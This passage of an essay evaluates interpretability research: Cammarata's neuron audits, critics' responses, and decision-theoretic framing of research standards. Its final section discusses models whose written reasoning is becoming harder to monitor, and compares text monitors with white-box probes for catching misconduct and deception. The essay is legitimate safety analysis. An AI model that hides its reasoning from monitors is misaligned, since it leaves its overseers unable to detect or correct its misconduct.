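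Cammarata also retrained the model with later improvements in design, keeping the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, one would expect a smaller network's neurons to combine more unrelated things, but they covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while a larger network's neurons covered particular kinds of car. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, also cites the essay's findings that layers reduced to very few neurons stayed interpretable and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

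For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron can push in two opposite directions, each called a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron expands beyond its first function during training. One neuron began with "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

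If this is right, researchers could study a network directly. A reply to Africa points out that they could trace circuits without first training transcoders, which are networks that imitate a model's layers using a dictionary of features. Dean Ball of OpenAI called the day of publication possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and a colleague who posts as roon thought that alignment could now become a normal science. Ball is more careful in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He explains that if interpretability were a solved science, developers could switch off a model's tendency to deceive or watch for deception as it happens, but that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows.

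Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch. Potts defends the field, but evidently not every hopeful claim made within it. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of leading models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Both his figure and Cammarata's 90% could be true, because knowing what activates a neuron is different from knowing how millions of neurons produce an answer together.

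### How the essay does against the standards

The work on image models is a good example of the third standard, a prediction that could fail. Shrinking the network might have produced neurons with no common theme, but Cammarata reports that it didn't. Changing the design while keeping the data and size fixed also gives good causal evidence about why the last layer was messy and what made the neurons easier to label. Meeting the second standard would take a separate intervention to test whether a given label explains the model's output.

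The 90% figure for language models is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the number as precise. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a better comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The sample is big enough, with a standard error of about 2 points. But the tools and the criterion have both changed since 2023, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from better tools.

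Cammarata advises people who are stuck on a neuron to imagine describing it without using groups of nouns, which is how the description "cats and cars" became "a V shape". This may be excellent advice for forming hypotheses, but it also makes it easier to find a theme where none exists. One neuron, for example, supposedly tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. An ingenious person (or language model) could probably find a label this elaborate to fit many random collections of text.

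A simple control would measure the problem. Mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons, present them as the work of one, and count how often the auditors find a single job. If they do so for a share $f$ of these fakes, and always recognise a genuine single job, then a reported rate of 90% corresponds to a true rate of

$$t = \frac{0.90 - f}{1 - f}.$$

The true rate is 89% when $f = 0.1$, so the criticism hardly matters, but it falls to 80% when $f = 0.5$ and to 50% when $f = 0.8$. Some of Cammarata's cases would probably pass such a test. One neuron in a frontier model responded to "pr" but also to strings of encoded characters that looked random. When Cammarata decoded the strings, they also contained "pr" words, a match that choosing a vague label could not have produced.

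Even a true rate of 90% wouldn't resolve Nanda's main worry that nobody can guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something dangerous only when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, but its 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and labelling each neuron correctly doesn't check any of those pairs. Cammarata, by contrast, expects the problem to shrink as more neurons are explained, because each one limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Both could be right, since the crossword effect might make most of a network easy to explain and still leave a rare, harmful combination unnoticed.

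Labelling neurons also isn't a practical task in Marks's sense, so the audit figures don't show whether it meets the fourth, fifth or sixth standard. A fair test would give investigators neuron labels in an audit like AuditBench and check whether they find more hidden behaviours than with a sparse autoencoder or ordinary prompts. Until someone does this, Nanda's reaction seems right for anyone choosing a tool to use next month. But the experiments on image models are a better reason for optimism than Nanda allows when deciding whether to continue with complete reverse-engineering, since superposition was one of the main reasons for giving up on it.

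### How much time is left

People who expect dangerous AI systems soon have less use for slow research. Suppose an ambitious programme needs eight years and has a 10% chance of removing 30% of the risk, while a modest one is certain to remove 1% within a year. With plenty of time, the ambitious programme is better because it removes 3% of the risk on average. If there is only a 20% chance of having eight years, that average falls to 0.6% and the modest programme is better. Two researchers could agree on every fact about both programmes and still choose differently because one expects to have more time.

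Google DeepMind's researchers consider short timelines plausible and expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models. If those systems turn out quite different, proxy tasks on current models would lose much of their value, although the team replies that the same would be true of almost all experimental safety research.

Short timelines don't always favour modest projects, though. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* quotes a post in which Cammarata expects ambitious interpretability to be solved by the time people need it most, because automated researchers keep improving. If AI agents can do eight years of interpretability research in two, the ambitious programme may be finished in time. People can measure the speed of automated research, and could start by checking whether agents' labels for neurons predict behaviour as well as labels made by people.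 They will learn when dangerous systems arrive only after they have had to choose between modest and ambitious projects.

### Which mistake costs more

A strict standard makes it less likely that researchers will accept a worthless method and more likely that they will discard a useful one. Let $A$ be the cost of wrongly accepting a method, $D$ the cost of wrongly discarding it, and $p$ the probability that it works. Accepting it is the better choice when $(1-p)A < pD$, which means when

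$$p > \frac{A}{A+D}.$$

For a company that plans to rely on a lie detector in place of other precautions, $A$ might be nine times $D$, so the detector would need a 90% chance of working. For a student choosing a research topic, $D$ might be nine times $A$, and a 10% chance would be enough. Someone who thinks the method has a 50% chance of working should therefore decline to rely on it but welcome the student's research.

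Much of the argument between Potts and Hendrycks fits this pattern. Potts has seen several unfashionable fields become central and is afraid of steering people away from the next one. Hendrycks has watched years of effort go into an approach that Hendrycks thinks was never likely to work. Google DeepMind's team wishes it had discovered the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders sooner. Cammarata's essay adds a possible case of wrongful acceptance. In 2020, Cammarata and others illustrated superposition with a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, to be recovered later. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network recovers it, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. If that is correct, asking for a second example might have saved the field a great deal of work, but it might also have ended many useful projects that had only one good example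 at first.

How bad a mistake is also depends on who is choosing. If one team wrongly drops sparse autoencoders, others can continue and the mistake is easy to reverse. If every funder and reviewer applies the same rule, nobody is left to discover that it was a mistake. Experiments can change $p$, but they can't determine how bad each mistake would be. This part of the disagreement will therefore remain even if the evidence improves, and people could reduce it only by saying which decision a standard is for.

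### A method or an understanding

Google DeepMind's post sets different standards for methods and explanations. A method has to beat simpler ones, usually on a task relevant to safety. An explanation of some behaviour should matter for safety, and it needs to make surprising predictions that turn out to be correct. The team thinks most useful results so far have been about methods, because facts about a current model may not be true of its successors. For example, its study of how models represent whether they know about a person or place was more valuable as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find unexpected things than for what it revealed about false answers.

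Some disputes become much smaller once this is clear. Cammarata's claim that superposition did not cause the mess in InceptionV1 is about understanding, so it would be odd to reject it because neurons work poorly for detecting lies. The advice to study neurons directly instead of training dictionaries is about method, and labelling a thousand neurons well would not show that the advice is good. Researchers who praise the claim may therefore not disagree with researchers who doubt the advice.

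One remaining disagreement is whether understanding has value when it comes from a model that nobody worries about. Potts wants deep theory because it leads to new techniques in the long run. Google DeepMind's team gives more weight to whether a finding will carry over to other models. Researchers can test that by taking an explanation from one model, writing down what it implies for the next, and checking whether it holds there.

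### Will reading the text keep working?

The case for simple methods is strongest when models write down their reasoning. Google DeepMind's researchers were pleasantly surprised by how well reading it worked, and it is often the first thing they try. Lindsey expects this approach to become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A white-box method that performs worse than a text monitor today might therefore perform better than one in two years, even if the method itself hasn't improved.

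Lindsey's examples are good evidence that the baseline is weakening, but they don't show that white-box tools will do better. The activation readers in the CHIVE study gave no uplift even on ordinary conversations, and a larger model that reasons silently may be harder for them to read too. Suppose a text monitor catches 90% of some kind of misconduct today and a probe catches 70%. If the text monitor falls to 60%, the probe is the better choice only if it still catches more than 60%. Researchers who cite the decline of written reasoning as a reason to relax the fifth standard are assuming that white-box tools will hold up well enough to overtake text monitors.

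Experiments can settle this part of the disagreement more directly than the others. Researchers can run the same audit on successive models, with and without access to the written reasoning, and record how the performance of white-box and black-box tools changes. They can also test harder conditions now. Google DeepMind suggests simulating a model too advanced for people to judge by forbidding researchers to read a model's output and letting them show it only to a weaker model. If white-box tools begin to do better than black-box tools under that restriction, researchers have a good reason to keep developing them even though they do worse today. If they still do worse, the hope that they will become necessary is no reason to expect them to work.
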